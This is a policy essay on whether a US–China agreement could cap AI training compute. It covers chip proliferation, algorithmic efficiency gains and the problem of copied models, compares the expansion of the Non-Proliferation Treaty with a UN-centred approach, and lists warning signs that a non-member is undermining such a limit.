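In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI asked whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He starts from a regime like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, with a cap on training compute and monitored data centres. He thinks a US–China agreement could plausibly form the core, with each power bringing in its allies. But this gets harder if AI development spreads to more countries, or if fewer countries align with either power.

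If AI chips spread to more countries, more governments would have to cooperate. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. He thinks pressure could deal with a few states that refuse to cooperate, unless they have too many untracked chips.

Better algorithms have the same effect because they reduce the number of chips a state needs. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If H100s run at the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a country would need 16,000 of them for a year to match Grok 4's estimated training compute. The table shows how many it would need to train an equally capable model as algorithms improve.

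| Years of progress | Chips needed if compute needs fall threefold a year | If they fall sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 270 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 4 |

At the slower rate, a cap could remain useful for several years if governments lowered it regularly. At the faster rate, almost any government, and many companies, could train such a model within two years. A ban on research should slow this progress, but only in countries that enforce it.

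Russia could obtain even 16,000 chips. They would cost about $1.8 billion at the October price in China for servers with H200s, and would be less than 1% of China's estimated total. A US–China cap should therefore ban chip transfers to non-members and hold each country responsible for chips that leave its territory.

Copied models are a harder problem. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest open models occupy about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If Russia stole a dangerous model, a cap on training would not stop Russia from running it, though doing so on a large scale would still take many more chips.

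Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, but thinks states that refuse inspections could later accept them. This suggests that the United States and China should act early to stop dangerous releases and leave some disputes about membership for later.

Barnett's recommendations include tracking chips, offering small buyers remote access instead of hardware, and allowing chipmaking machines only into countries likely to accept monitoring. He says such steps would be a relatively small burden today. That is true for the United States, but the steps would keep other countries dependent on foreign chips, the kind of monopoly that Russia's UN draft opposes. He gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows how much spread would be too much.

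### Starting with two powers or with everyone

Two governments can agree faster than 193, especially when agreement requires consensus. If each of the convention's 128 parties had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. The General Assembly avoids this problem by voting, but its resolutions do not bind states to limit their AI. So even if relative gains matter less among many states, as Snidal argues, a larger group would not necessarily agree more easily.

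The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a two-power deal can expand. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other governments then won stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992. India never joined, because it objected to a treaty that recognised only five nuclear powers.

India now takes a similar position on AI and nuclear weapons. In October 2026, it supported leaving decisions on nuclear use to humans and argued that progress towards disarmament requires a universal, non-discriminatory framework, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India might therefore accept the content of a three-power rule but object to joining on terms that others wrote.

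China publicly favours a wider approach. In October it released the Xiong'an Vision, a plan for AI rules centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Mills (2026) reported in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that the UN's advisory body found 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. In 2024, 140 states supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

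The United States rejects this approach, and its representative told the Security Council in September that it opposed global management of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that some major powers were trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. American opposition lets China support UN rules without showing that it would accept rules that put it at a disadvantage. Sharing more open models could also undermine a limit on AI capabilities by giving more countries a starting point for building dangerous systems.

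Countries outside a two-power deal have good reasons to object. They would face the dangers of AI without a vote on how to control them, and a freeze could keep them out of an industry they have barely entered. The Straits Times reported that smaller countries feared the three leaders in Shenzhen wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence, perhaps by deciding Ukraine's future without consulting Kyiv or Europe.

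For a capability limit, starting with the United States and China still looks more practical than waiting for everyone. They could publish the terms on which other countries may join, including access to existing models, chips for permitted work and a vote at the first review. These terms would give other countries a better reason to join than a threat to cut off their chips. The two powers would need the main chipmaking countries to take part from the beginning, and should invite any country whose laboratories could catch up before the first review.

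### Signs that a third party is about to undo the limit

The clearest warning sign would be a non-member acquiring more chips than its known companies and public services could use. Auditors should recalculate the dangerous number of chips each year, because 5,300 chips a year from now might do what 16,000 do today. They should also watch chip imports in neighbouring countries, since a sudden rise could mean those countries were passing chips on to the non-member.

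A non-member might instead publish a model close to the level where the parties had paused. If that country had few chips, inspectors would suspect that someone had found a better algorithm or copied a model from a paused laboratory. They would need to find out which, because chip export controls would do little against a stolen model. Researchers leaving the paused laboratories for the same foreign employer would be an earlier clue.

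A country outside the agreement becomes a greater threat to it if one of the parties protects that country. If China refused to discuss a Russian data centre full of Chinese chips, the United States would have reason to treat the project as a Chinese attempt to break out of the limits. China would see American silence about a similar project in an allied country the same way. The agreement should therefore require each party to answer questions about chips it has supplied to others, and let the other party suspend a matching part of its own obligations if the answers are inadequate.
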